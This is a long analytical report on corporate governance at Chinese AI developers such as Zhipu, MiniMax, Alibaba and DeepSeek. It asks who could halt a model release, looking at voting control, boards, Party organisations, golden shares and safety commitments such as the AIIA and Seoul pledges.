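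The rules on related parties place a real limit on a company's controllers. When shareholders voted in June on Zhipu's past dealings with related parties, 15 shareholders with an interest in those dealings, including the whole concert group, had to abstain and leave the decision to the others. A company could give independent directors a similar role when its founders want to release a model that failed a safety test, but none of the eight policies covers that situation.

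Zhipu's prospectus of 30 December 2025 lists changing AI regulation among the company's main risks, because new rules could bring significant compliance costs. This is evidence that the state can constrain Zhipu's products, but it does not identify who at the company would respond to a government order or halt a release without one.

Zhipu's financial reporting presents model launches as commercial achievements. The business review in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* covers the rapid succession of models from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5 and reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent integrated GLM-5 within 24 hours of its release. It does not name a safety or ethics body, or anyone who approves launches. Zhipu's answers to an outside safety survey are a better source on both.

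The same results also help show how much Zhipu could withdraw after a release. In 2025 it earned 534 million yuan, or 74% of its revenue, from models installed on customers' own servers or private clouds. It earned 190 million yuan from its cloud service, which it can switch off itself. To withdraw an installed model, Zhipu would need the customer's cooperation or a contractual right, and perhaps physical access.

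### The planned Shanghai listing

Zhipu's board agreed on 1 June 2026 to apply for a second listing, on Shanghai's STAR Market. Zhipu plans to issue new shares there, called A shares, that would make up between 2% and 8% of its total shares after the issue. By 17 June the securities regulator's website showed that Zhipu had reached the final check of its "tutoring", the compulsory preparation that an investment bank gives a company before it applies to list. Shareholders approved the plan on 22 June.

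Some media then reported that Zhipu had withdrawn. *智谱回应“A股上市辅导撤回”传闻* (可, 2026) reported that the company denied this on 7 July and said the tutoring was complete. The listing had not happened by the end of November. Zhipu's monthly return of its share capital, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (智谱, 2026), lists Hong Kong shares and unlisted shares but no A shares. There had also been no report of the Shanghai exchange accepting an application. Zhipu does not seem to have dropped the plan, though. The June approval is valid for 12 months. Shareholders had also confirmed related-party transactions up to March 2026 in June, and the November meeting extended this to September, which is the kind of update a company makes when it is preparing an application.

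The delay affects which articles of association apply. Shareholders approved two sets of amendments in June. The change of English name took effect at once, but the amendments for the Shanghai listing take effect only when Zhipu completes the share issue, as do the new versions of the eight internal policies. An investigator who treated the draft articles from June as current would be citing rules that are not yet in force.

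The listing could also weaken the concert group. If the group has kept all its shares, it would have about 35% of the votes at a meeting with June's turnout, just over the third needed to block a change to the articles. Zhipu also has convertible bonds that could become 26.4 million new shares. If it issued all of these and the maximum number of A shares, the group's stake would fall to about 24%, or 31% of the votes at the same turnout. Other shareholders could then, in theory, write a safety committee into the articles against the founders' wishes, though few investors seem likely to want to.

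A Shanghai prospectus would give investigators a second long document to search, and it would have to identify Zhipu's actual controller. On 18 June 2026, the Shanghai Stock Exchange published guidelines for developers of large AI models that apply under the STAR Market's fifth listing standard (*SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set*, 2026). According to LexisNexis' *SSE Issues the Fifth Listing Standard of the STAR Market* (2026), the requirements cover four areas, including a company's technological advantages and the approvals it has obtained. Zhipu may apply under a different standard, but if it uses this one, its application should show which approvals its models needed, and so which outside bodies could have refused them.

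### MiniMax: most of the votes in one person's hands

It is much easier to tell who controls MiniMax, a Shanghai developer that also listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its founder, Yan Junjie, held 72.1% of the votes at listing because some of the company's shares carry extra votes. On most matters he can therefore pass an ordinary resolution without other shareholders' votes, which Zhipu's eight shareholders cannot do even together. Hong Kong's rules remove the extra votes for a few decisions, such as changing the articles of association or appointing independent directors.

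Yan is also chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. The chapter *Directors and Senior Management* in MiniMax's draft prospectus lists among his responsibilities AI research strategy and the duty to "make major business decisions of our Group". Releasing a flagship model is surely a major business decision for a company that sells models. But MiniMax gives the same duty, in the same words, to Yun Yeyi, its chief operating officer. This wording suggests that either could approve a release, but it doesn't cover what happens if they disagree. Yan's votes and more senior post suggest that he would prevail.

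The board also includes two research leads, Zhao Pengyu for language models and Zhou Yucong for visual models. The prospectus lists their responsibilities as research and development. They would hear of a dangerous test result early and could raise it as directors, but they work for Yan, who could also use his votes to remove them. Zhou is the legal representative of the Shanghai operating company, which is another case of a founder leaving that role to someone else.

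Chen Yingjie, a non-executive director of MiniMax, is a managing director in Alibaba's strategic investment department. Alibaba therefore has an employee on a rival developer's board, but he has one of nine votes, and MiniMax describes his role as giving strategic advice.

MiniMax has four board committees: audit, nomination, remuneration and corporate governance. The exchange requires a corporate governance committee at companies with weighted voting rights, to protect other shareholders from the founder. The audit committee's main duties include examining the company's risk management and making recommendations to the board, but a recommendation would not bind Yan. Even this filing, which comes close to identifying who decides, describes no explicit power to stop a model.

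### Alibaba: from the Qwen team to the board

Alibaba's annual report covers the year to 31 March, and the company publishes a separate environmental, social and governance report. Both describe a group with hundreds of subsidiaries, so it is best to start with the team that builds Qwen and work up through the group.

Tongyi Lab, which developed Qwen, was a research unit in Alibaba's cloud business under Zhou Jingren, the business's chief technology officer. In March 2026 Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead and best-known public representative, announced that he was leaving. Later that month Alibaba moved Tongyi Lab and the Qwen app into a new business group, Alibaba Token Hub, led by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. The model team then reported to the board through Zhou and Wu. Alibaba reorganises often, so any description of its reporting lines needs a date.

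Wu already ran both the group and its cloud business, so the reorganisation mainly removed a layer of management between him and the Qwen laboratory. He can very probably stop any Qwen release that he knows about, and he is now more likely to hear of one. Zhou's position suggests that he could also hold back a model, at least until Wu overruled him. Both conclusions rest on their jobs, not on a published release policy.

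Stock exchange filings also need not cover everyone who influences a model release. Hong Kong's rules require an announcement when a director or chief executive leaves. Lin was neither, so they did not require Alibaba to announce his departure, even though he may have had more influence over individual Qwen releases than anyone on the board.

The board is above Wu, and its membership depends heavily on the Alibaba Partnership, a small group of mostly senior managers. Alibaba's articles of association give the Partnership the exclusive right to nominate up to a simple majority of the directors. Shareholders vote on its nominees, but if they reject one, the Partnership can appoint someone else to the seat until the next annual meeting. Shareholders would need 95% of the votes at a meeting to remove the nomination right.

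The Partnership chooses most of the board but has no role in approving products. It works on the timescale of annual meetings, so it could not stop a launch the next day. Its influence on releases is indirect. Most partners are or were Alibaba managers, so the executives who launch a model have colleagues in the Partnership, and often a vote of their own. The resulting board could still overrule Wu, but it is less independent of him than one that outside shareholders had chosen.

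Alibaba announced a technology ethics governance committee in September 2022. The committee's name suggests a role in releases but does not establish one. A passage in the sustainability report stating that model teams must submit releases to the committee and abide by its refusal would be good evidence that it can halt a release. Statements of principle or figures for staff training would not be enough. The same test applies to the group's security department, which the Future of Life Institute describes as the second layer of Alibaba's safety work. A security team that tests every model may have the power to block one, or it may only send its results to the people who decide.

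### Why a halted release may never appear in a filing

Hong Kong law requires a listed company to promptly disclose specific, non-public information that is likely to materially affect its share price. A company can delay disclosure in some cases, such as while an unfinished negotiation or a trade secret remains confidential. If Zhipu postponed a model it had never announced, investors would have no launch date to compare with, and the company could reasonably decide it had nothing to report.

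Cancelling a flagship model, by contrast, would probably move Zhipu's share price enough to require an announcement. On 17 June 2026, according to 财经网, Zhipu's market value was HK$740 billion, although its 2025 revenue was only 724 million yuan. Investors were plainly paying for models that did not yet exist. Alibaba's revenue is around a trillion yuan a year, most of it from other businesses, so it could hold back a Qwen model for months without a material effect on the group. For either company, a required announcement would have to disclose the event and its likely financial effect, but would not have to name the person who made the decision.

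If a company's filings don't mention a power to halt releases, that is therefore stronger evidence about its board committees than about groups of staff below the board. Under Hong Kong's governance code, listed companies are expected to publish the terms of reference of their audit, remuneration and nomination committees. If one of those committees could veto a release, the power should appear there, so its absence is fairly good evidence that the committee does not have it. No comparable expectation covers staff groups. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is one such group, and outsiders know about it because OpenAI chose to publish a policy. Zhipu or Alibaba could have an equivalent that had often stopped models, and still have no reason to mention it to investors.

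## What Communist Party organisations inside companies can decide

Most large Chinese companies have a Communist Party organisation, but documents written for investors are a poor source of information about these organisations. Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, had a Party committee when it published a prospectus of about 750 pages in October 2020. The prospectus mentioned the Party once, in the title of a document in an appendix (Johnson, 2023, *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector*).

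Employees who are Party members form a branch, usually of three to fifty people. A company with more than about a hundred Party members usually has a Party committee above its branches. A secretary leads each branch and committee. A Party organisation might affect a model release because it has some power to object, or because its secretary also has a senior job in the company.

### What the law gives the Party

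Article 18 of the Company Law, which applies to every company, entitles a Party organisation to support for its activities but gives it no say over the business. In practice, that support means things like a room and time for meetings. Article 17 requires a company to ask for its trade union's opinion before deciding any major question about its operations. On the text of the law, a union at DeepSeek would therefore have a stronger claim than a Party branch to be consulted before an important launch.

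Article 170 of the Company Law gives the Party organisation in a state-invested company a "leading role" and says it shall "study and discuss" major matters of operation and management. The article does not say that the organisation decides them. The Party's constitution, however, tells Party committees in state-owned enterprises to both discuss and decide major matters. Party rules also require these committees to discuss such matters before the board does, so a committee that objects can probably stop a proposal before the directors vote on it.

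Article 168 limits the term "state-invested" to companies that the state owns entirely or controls through its capital. The state has invested in both DeepSeek and Zhipu, but its stakes are far too small for control, so Article 170 applies to neither. It is less clear whether Article 170 applies to StepFun, a Shanghai developer. WireScreen reports that Shanghai state investors joined StepFun's January 2026 funding round but does not yet have the size of their stakes.

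Some of DeepSeek's investors are state-owned. China Mobile supplied about 7.7% of the November funding round, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). That works out to about 1.3% of DeepSeek. China Mobile's Party committee may well have discussed the investment. The committee can influence how China Mobile invests its money, but this gives it no influence over DeepSeek's models, since investors in that round reportedly received no votes.

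Article 33 of the Party constitution gives Party organisations a narrower role in private companies. They carry out Party policy, guide and supervise the company's compliance with the law, lead the trade union and youth league, and promote the company's healthy development. If a launch would break a regulation, a branch secretary could object, citing the duty to supervise compliance. The secretary could also use the union's right to give an opinion. In either case, managers would at most have to listen, and could then go ahead with the launch.

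Practice at state-owned companies is a bad guide to DeepSeek or Zhipu for another reason. Party and state bodies choose a state-owned company's top managers, and its Party secretary is usually also its chairman, so a manager who ignores the Party committee risks his career. At DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng controls the votes that decide who runs the company. A Party secretary there is probably an employee whom Liang could reassign, though he might hesitate to offend the local officials who supervise the branch.

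A private company can give its Party organisation more power by writing that power into its articles of association, which bind directors and executives. If the articles required the Party committee's consent before any model launch and the board approved a launch without it, a shareholder would have 60 days to ask a court to cancel the board's resolution. Such a clause would give the committee formal authority, but a court case would come too late to stop an upload of weights.

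### How to search for a Party organisation

Local Party committees supervise most branches in private companies and publish much of the news about them, so a search for a company's branch starts with finding the right district. Digits three to eight of a company's social credit code identify the place that registered it. They are 330105 (Gongshu district) for DeepSeek's Hangzhou company and 110108 (Haidian district) for its Beijing company.

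The most useful search terms are 党支部 (Party branch), 党委 (Party committee), 书记 (secretary) and 党建 (Party-building, the Party's term for organising its members). An investigator would search for each term with the company's legal name, then with its brand name.

| Source | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company and district Party-building pages | That a branch exists, its founding date and often its secretary's name | Whether managers consult it about products |
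| Recruitment notices | A paid job in Party affairs and the duties that go with it | Whether the person has any influence |
| Local government news | Visits and ceremonies, with the names and titles of those present | What officials asked for in private |
| Articles of association | Any role for the Party organisation in company decisions | Whether managers respect it |
| Executives' biographies | Whether the secretary is also a senior manager | Which of the two posts gives that person authority |

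A mention of the Party in a company's articles may mean very little, because the securities regulator's model articles for companies listed in mainland China include a sentence that repeats Article 18. If Zhipu lists in Shanghai, its articles will almost certainly contain that sentence, but this would show only that its lawyers used the template. A list of matters that the Party organisation must discuss before the board votes would be much better evidence, particularly if it included model launches.

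Failing to find a Party branch at a company is weak evidence that it doesn't have one. Any workplace with at least three full Party members is supposed to have a Party organisation, but small companies often share a branch with others in the same office park, and the branch's name may not include the company's.

A subsidiary's Party organisation can also answer to a Party body outside its parent company. Alibaba (Beijing) Software Services belongs to the Hangzhou group, but Johnson found that its Party committee answers to a Party body in Beijing's Chaoyang district. He writes that this body controls appointments to the subsidiary's leadership. A branch at DeepSeek's Beijing company could similarly answer to officials in Haidian, so a search confined to Hangzhou would miss it.

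### DeepSeek, High-Flyer and Zhipu

Two web searches in late 2026 found no public record of a Party branch or secretary at DeepSeek or its sister company High-Flyer. The Chinese-language search covered only High-Flyer, and the English-language search covered both companies. Neither covered district Party-building pages, recruitment notices or the companies' own websites, where such a record is most likely to appear.

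Journalists and analysts who looked into DeepSeek's official connections in early 2025 did not report a Party branch either. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025) describes strong connections with the Party. Its evidence is Liang's invitation to a meeting with the premier and a government certificate that recognised a High-Flyer company as a "high-tech enterprise". The certificate is a weak sign of Party ties, since, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'*, 13,191 companies in Zhejiang province received one in 2023. The Jamestown report, which draws on recruitment notices, registrations and government lists, mentions no Party organisation at DeepSeek. However, its subject is early signs of technical ability, so its researchers may not have looked for one.

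DeepSeek probably has enough Party members for a branch. The Party has about 100 million members, roughly 7% of China's population, and the share is higher among graduates. One company profile counted 139 research staff in January 2025, and even at 7%, about ten of them would be members. A branch of that size is very unlikely to stop a release Liang wants, because he controls nearly all the votes in the company. It could still warn him, or tell district officials about a danger he had ignored.

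A Chinese-language web search for a Party branch or secretary at Zhipu also found nothing. The search did not cover district Party pages or Zhipu's articles of association, which are public. Government news about Zhipu is easy to find but tends to be about products. For example, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) reports the model's test rankings and the company's origins at Tsinghua.

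The founders' biographies would not show whether Zhipu has its own Party branch. If Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, is a Party member, he would normally belong to a branch at the university.

Party membership seems to be uncommon among the best-known people in Chinese AI. WireScreen counts seven members among the 52 people on a February 2025 list, whom it describes as officials, laboratory directors and one chief executive. Liang and Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, are both on the list, but at most one of them is among the seven, because only one of the seven is a chief executive. The Party does not publish a register of its members, so the true number could be higher.

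### Alibaba's Party secretary

Far more is public about Alibaba. Its first Party branch dates from 2000, a year after the company's founding. By 2018 Alibaba had about 7,000 Party members in more than 200 branches, and a Chinese internet industry federation later put the number of members above 16,000.

The chairmen of the House Select Committee on the CCP and Senate Committee on Aging (2025) gave a much lower figure, just over 2,000, in a letter urging the US securities regulator to act against Chinese companies. That is close to Johnson's figure for the early 2010s, so the letter most likely repeats an old number. The chairmen also listed a Party branch at 17 of the 20 Chinese companies in their table, which they called typical. Because branches are so common, the existence of a branch at Alibaba is weak evidence of how much power the branch has.

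Alibaba's Party organisation extended to Alibaba Cloud, the business that later developed Qwen. A photograph posted online in October 2018 shows an internal chart with Party organisations in several subsidiaries, including the cloud business. The chart predates Qwen by several years, and Alibaba moved the Qwen laboratory out of the cloud business in March 2026, so the chart is not evidence that Party members now review models.

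The secretary of Alibaba's Party committee was Shao Xiaofeng, a former police officer who had led a criminal investigation brigade in Hangzhou. He joined Alibaba in 2005 as head of cybersecurity and later served as president of its payments business, secretary general of the group and chief risk officer. In early 2018 he said in a magazine published by the General Office of the Party's Central Committee that he was responsible for strategic decisions, business direction and risk. He also described himself as convenor of the Alibaba Partnership, which nominates most of the group's directors, and said that Party secretary was among his most important posts.

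Someone with all these jobs could very likely have held back a product. But a chief risk officer can object to a launch without being Party secretary, and Johnson's account of Alibaba includes no case in which the Party committee overruled a manager. Shao was also writing for a Party magazine, so he had good reason to make his Party post sound important, and Johnson accepts that he may have exaggerated. Better evidence would be a record of the committee deciding to stop a product before any executive did, or of a secretary with no management job stopping one.

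The evidence about Shao is also old. The last firm date for him as secretary is November 2019. Johnson believed in 2023 that Shao still led the committee, and the congressional letter of May 2025 mentions a former police officer without naming him. More recent evidence is needed to show that Shao is still secretary, and separate evidence to show that he has a role in Qwen releases.

### Special management shares

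The state can also gain a say in a private company by buying a special management share, often called a golden share in English. This is typically a stake of about 1% in a mainland subsidiary. A state fund buys the stake, and the subsidiary changes its articles to give the fund a board seat and sometimes a veto over content. The company register shows the new shareholder and director but not the veto.

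ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the clearest case. In April 2021, state bodies including the internet regulator (the CAC) took a 1% stake in a Beijing subsidiary behind ByteDance's Chinese video and news apps. A CAC official, Wu Shugang, joined the subsidiary's board. Johnson reports that the Financial Times examined the subsidiary's charter and found that Wu had a say over business strategy and investment plans and a vote on the top three executives. He could also appoint the editor-in-chief and the chair of a "content safety committee".

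This is better evidence than anything known about Shao, because a company charter grants the power to a named position. That power covers what appears on ByteDance's Chinese platforms. If ByteDance added a chatbot to its news app, the committee might well claim a say over it. ByteDance also develops large models, but no published evidence shows that Wu's powers extend to the release of model weights or to an API.

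Entities linked to the Party acquired golden shares in important Alibaba subsidiaries in 2022, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP and the Senate Committee on Aging. The shares came with board seats and vetoes over sensitive content and data operations. The chairmen's profile of Alibaba does not name the subsidiaries. News reports based on the company register identified one in January 2023, when a company linked to a CAC investment fund took 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology, an Alibaba media business. No public source reports such a share in the part of Alibaba that develops Qwen. The congressional table also marks Baidu, another model developer, as having a golden share, but does not show which subsidiary is involved or what the holder can veto.

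TikTok's chief executive told US senators that the state's stake in the ByteDance subsidiary was needed to get a licence for news apps. If that is the usual reason for such stakes, the state is less likely to hold one in a company that offers models but no news service. No published source so far describes such a stake in DeepSeek or Zhipu.

The national AI fund, a state investor, holds a small voting stake in DeepSeek. This stake would work like a special management share if DeepSeek's unpublished new articles gave the fund a board seat or a veto. The most practical check is to look in the register for a new director who has worked for the fund. Hidden rights of this kind are less likely at Zhipu, because the Hong Kong exchange generally requires early investors to give up special rights when a company lists.

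### Has the Party absorbed private companies?

Johnson argues that the Party has absorbed China's private companies so thoroughly that they are no longer meaningfully private. He says Party committees "function like a parallel governance structure", and that boards and securities filings no longer show who is in control. If he is right, an investigator who relied on shareholdings and job titles would identify people who can make decisions only as long as the Party lets them.

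His argument depends as much on individual members as on committees. Party members promise to put the Party's interests first and keep its secrets. The Party's discipline commission can investigate and detain members who disobey, including company executives. Shao wrote that Party members held most of Alibaba's key management positions. An official who wanted to stop a Qwen release might therefore only need to call a manager who is a member. The argument is weaker for DeepSeek and Zhipu, where there is much less evidence that the people in charge belong to the Party.

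Even if Johnson is right, the Party might take little interest in an ordinary model launch. He writes that its control of Alibaba "is not about micromanaging decisions about technology or commerciality" but about strategy. Publishing one more Qwen model is mostly a technical and commercial decision. A Party committee with the influence he describes would be more likely to get involved in deciding whether Alibaba should publish weights at all, which is closer to strategy.

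Ant's history is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Johnson's view, which suggests that power at Alibaba passed from its founder, Jack Ma, to the Party committee system around 2018. In October 2020 Ma publicly criticised financial regulators, and in early November the authorities suspended Ant's share offering, which would have been the largest in the world. If the Party committees at Alibaba and Ant had controlled strategy, they should have been able to stop the offering quietly months earlier. Johnson could reply that Ma still had enough influence to resist the committees and that the later crackdown removed it, but that would mean authorities outside the company held the decisive power in 2020.

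Others see Party organisations in private technology companies as mostly recruiting, training and liaising with government. Huang (2026), writing in Zhejiang Daily, the provincial Party newspaper, describes work of this kind in Binjiang, a Hangzhou district with many technology companies. The district has set up eight teams to look after AI companies, and it assigns companies an adviser, a liaison officer and a Party worker. Officials visit every company that moves in, and monthly meetings deal with problems such as access to computing power and data. The district says it has answered more than 820 requests from companies since the start of 2025. One company chairman credits an adviser with 27 million yuan in extra income from energy savings.

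Huang's article only partly supports the liaison view. A Party newspaper has more reason to print stories about helpful officials than to report that one of them made a company shelve a product. The article is also mainly about district staff, who may behave differently from a Party branch inside a company.

Some Party organisations have duties beyond liaison. Johnson found that those at technology companies commonly handle government affairs, personnel, and integrity and compliance. Huawei's Party committee is also its ethics and compliance committee. A committee with that role could plausibly review a dangerous model, though the integrity work Johnson describes at Ant was a campaign to promote honesty among staff.

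The best test of the two views is whether a Party body has ever changed a product decision, and ByteDance is again the closest example. In February 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 epidemic, it responded to calls from an internet industry Party committee in Wuhan, and from Xi Jinping himself, to suppress what the Party considered harmful information. Later that year, the CAC's Beijing office had ByteDance set up an internet content security committee. Party members on the staff acted as content "gatekeepers" and oversaw areas including technology and products. This went well beyond recruitment and training and changed what users could see.

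In both ByteDance cases, however, the demand came from outside the company, and Party members inside helped carry it out. This fits Johnson's view that the Party can direct a private company, but not the idea that a company's own Party committee makes the decisions. No comparable case involving an AI model release is publicly known. If a Party secretary at DeepSeek or Zhipu asked managers to hold back a model, the request would most likely have come from a regulator or a local official, and that person, not the secretary, would have the authority to halt the release.

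## Safety commitments and company statements about who is responsible for safety

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, promised to put somebody in charge of AI safety as part of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), or AIIA commitments. At a company that has kept this promise, an engineer who finds a dangerous test result just before a launch should know whom to contact. The commitments leave open whether that person can stop the launch.

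The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute under the industry ministry, drafted the text and runs the alliance's secretariat. It has also collected reports from the signatories on what they have done since.

### What the AIIA commitments require

Of the six commitments, Commitments I and II matter most for halting a release. Under Commitment I, a signatory promises to designate a leader responsible for AI safety and security and to form specialised teams that assess risks. It also promises to define "realistic" risk baselines, take appropriate safety measures when it publishes open-source models, and manage risk throughout development and deployment. Under Commitment II, it promises to red-team its models before each release or update, which means having experts attack them to find out how they fail.

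Commitment I creates the post of safety leader but gives it no powers, so a company can meet the commitment whether or not that person can cancel a launch. The Chinese term for the post, 安全负责人, could also mean a head of security. China's Cybersecurity Law already requires network operators to name a person responsible for network security. A company could therefore meet the commitment by adding AI to that person's duties, even though they would probably know less about biological weapons than about data leaks.

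The risk baselines are just as open. Each company chooses its own, and the text does not specify what happens to a model that falls short. If a company's baseline rules out practical help with building a biological weapon and a new model gives such help, the company could cancel the release, retrain the model, or add a filter and launch on time. All three would be consistent with Commitment I, though cancelling a launch takes far more authority than adding a filter.

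Commitment II is more useful, because testing before release gives someone inside the company the results in time to act on them. But the signatories did not promise to hold back models that fail the tests. A company that found a serious danger and released the model anyway would break the spirit of Commitment II, though arguably not its wording.

Commitment IV includes "clear accountability assignments" for security incidents, but only for the hardware and software that models run on. Someone responsible for these incidents could probably take a service offline during an attack, but would have no reason to be consulted about uploading model weights. Under Commitment V, signatories promise to disclose their safety governance measures, which could reasonably include the safety leader's name and powers. No safety leader's name seems to be public for DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba.

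Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing consultancy that specialises in AI safety, notes that the commitments have no binding enforcement measures. Singer argues in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that the industry ministry's backing still gives them some weight. He points out that the alliance's recommendations of 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The commitment to designate a safety leader could likewise become a legal requirement.

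### Zhipu's promise in Seoul

Zhipu had already signed a stronger pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies agreed to at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately reduced it. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes the British technology secretary's summary of the strictest part, a promise "to not develop or deploy AI models if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated".

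| | AIIA commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible people | A designated leader and specialised teams | Assigned roles and responsibilities |
| Limit on risk | "Realistic" baselines that each company defines | Thresholds for intolerable risk that each company defines |
| If a model exceeds the limit | Not covered | No development or deployment |
| Who makes that decision | Not covered | Left to each company |
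| Open-source models | "Appropriate" safety measures | No separate provision |

Singer suggests that the Chinese text may lack red lines because the government wants AI to boost the economy and does not want to appear to overregulate it. The AIIA commitments do mention open-source models, which is an advantage for anyone investigating Chinese developers.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. MiniMax was on the list of signatories by February 2025, and Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories that spring but did not name them. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba seems to have joined.

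The Seoul promise sets a condition for halting a release but does not specify who decides whether a model has met it. Each signatory was supposed to publish a framework stating its thresholds and who is responsible. Two years later, Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it had not published one "(yet)", so there is no public record of the thresholds for its promise not to deploy a dangerous model, or of who decides when they are met.

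Zhipu is not unusual in this. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers on China's new safety institute, found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if they approached a red line. Having signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 is therefore weak evidence of what any company would do now.

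A director or researcher at Zhipu who wanted to stop a release could still cite the company's promise as public acceptance that some models should not be released. This would strengthen their argument, but they would have to persuade whoever makes the decision.

### Who signed the AIIA commitments

A signature on a pledge like this can mislead in several ways, so an investigator would check four things:

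1. Which legal entity signed, matched to the company register by its Chinese name.
2. Which entity publishes the models, according to their licences and the terms of service for the app and API.
3. Whether the signatory controls that entity, or the other way round.
4. Whether any individual signed, and in what post.

The signatories' English names are unreliable. One translation lists DeepSeek as "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research Co., Ltd.", a literal rendering of 深度求索. A reader searching it for "DeepSeek" would find nothing and might conclude that the company had not signed. MiniMax is also easy to miss because it appears under its operating company's name, Shanghai Xiyu Technology.

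Zhipu's signature is the easiest to interpret because the signatory, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, is the group's parent company, which later listed in Hong Kong. Its board has the formal power to make the rest of the group keep the promise.

DeepSeek signed the safety commitments through its Beijing subsidiary, whose promise does not legally bind the Hangzhou parent. If the Hangzhou company uploads the weights, DeepSeek could in theory argue that the commitments do not cover the upload. The Beijing company has a role in the consumer service, since Italy's data protection authority addressed its January 2025 order against the app to both companies. The distinction probably matters little in practice because Liang Wenfeng controls both companies, but it makes the designated safety leader harder to identify, since that person could work for either one.

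Alibaba signed through Alibaba (China) Co., Ltd., a mainland subsidiary of the listed group, but the licence files published with many Qwen models name Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba presumably meant the promise to cover the whole group, but the list of signatories does not confirm this. The same uncertainty applies to ByteDance, which signed through its cloud business, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology.

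The list names no individuals, so it does not show who approved each company's signature. It is not evidence that the chief executive or legal representative did so, or that whoever approved the signature became the safety leader.

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, personally signed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) reports that Zhang was the only member of leadership at the eight developers it compares to sign. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, but nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had. The institute organised the statement, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the signatures.

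Zhang's signature is evidence of his opinions and binds only him. It matters because, as chief executive, he probably has day-to-day authority over Zhipu's releases, and his public support for a ban on the most dangerous systems may make him more willing to listen to a warning. But the statement concerns AI more powerful than any Zhipu has released, and signing it did not commit him to hold back an ordinary GLM model.

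### The disclosures of July 2025

According to Concordia AI, CAICT followed up on the AIIA commitments within months by asking signatories to send details by 15 March 2025, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they use for safety tests. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's equivalent policy as examples. OpenAI's framework names the people who decide on a release, so companies that followed the example closely would have had to do the same.

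By the time the results appeared in July 2025, five more companies had signed (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE), bringing the total to 22. Most of the five make phones, network equipment or security software. Moonshot had still not signed. CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, also gives a total of 22.

Eighteen companies disclosed 43 practices on a website run by CAICT and the alliance. According to CAICT, the practices cover safety team organisation, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. A description of a safety team's place in the company could be the best public evidence of who can halt a release. It might show, for instance, that the team reports directly to the chief executive or that a product cannot launch without the team's approval.

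The disclosures seem to fall well short of that. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), which covers the Shanghai conference where CAICT promoted them, describes them as brief summaries of common practices that are "relatively generic" and lack detailed insight into individual companies. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba were reportedly among the companies that disclosed, but no published analysis identifies a named safety leader or a power to stop a launch at any of the three.

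An investigator searching the website should look for powers over releases as well as job titles, using terms such as 上线审批 (approval before launch), 暂停发布 (suspend a release) and 一票否决 (a veto by a single person or body). A sentence that gives one of these powers to a named team would be good evidence of formal authority. A statement such as "The safety team participates in product reviews" would be much weaker evidence, because a participant may be overruled.

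CAICT's report lists Alibaba and Tencent among the companies that have set up organisations for AI safety governance. CAICT also says Alibaba manages risk throughout a product's life, with compliance requirements for personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property. CAICT thanks Alibaba (China) Co., Ltd. for helping with the report, so this account probably comes from Alibaba. The report does not identify the members of Alibaba's organisation or describe their powers. It contains no comparable description of DeepSeek or Zhipu.

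### Did companies sign the July 2025 Framework?

A second document with a similar name has caused confusion about who promised what. On 26 July 2025, CAICT's president led the Shanghai launch of the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) from the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). CnAISDA is a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and government-affiliated institutes.

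Published accounts disagree about which companies, if any, signed the Framework. The Future of Life Institute says DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud "signed on to" it. AI Frontiers calls it a "second round of commitments" from which DeepSeek was absent, which might suggest that DeepSeek had withdrawn its support. Others reply that it was only a work plan, which companies had not yet had an opportunity to sign.

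The Framework's text settles most of the dispute. It has the same form as the AIIA commitments, with seven promises instead of six, so it is more than a work plan. But its introduction names CnAISDA's members as launching it, and it lists no company signatories. CAICT later reported that companies had "signed" the 2024 commitments and that CAICT had "released" the Framework. The website listing the 22 signatories and 43 practices is also organised around the original six commitments.

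Most likely, companies signed only the 2024 text, and CAICT then published an expanded version that it planned to carry out with the existing signatories. Its announcement calls them "signatory companies" without specifying what they signed. If so, nothing can be inferred from DeepSeek's absence from a second round of signing, because there is no public evidence that one took place. The Future of Life Institute most likely listed the signatures on the 2024 text under the title of the expanded version.

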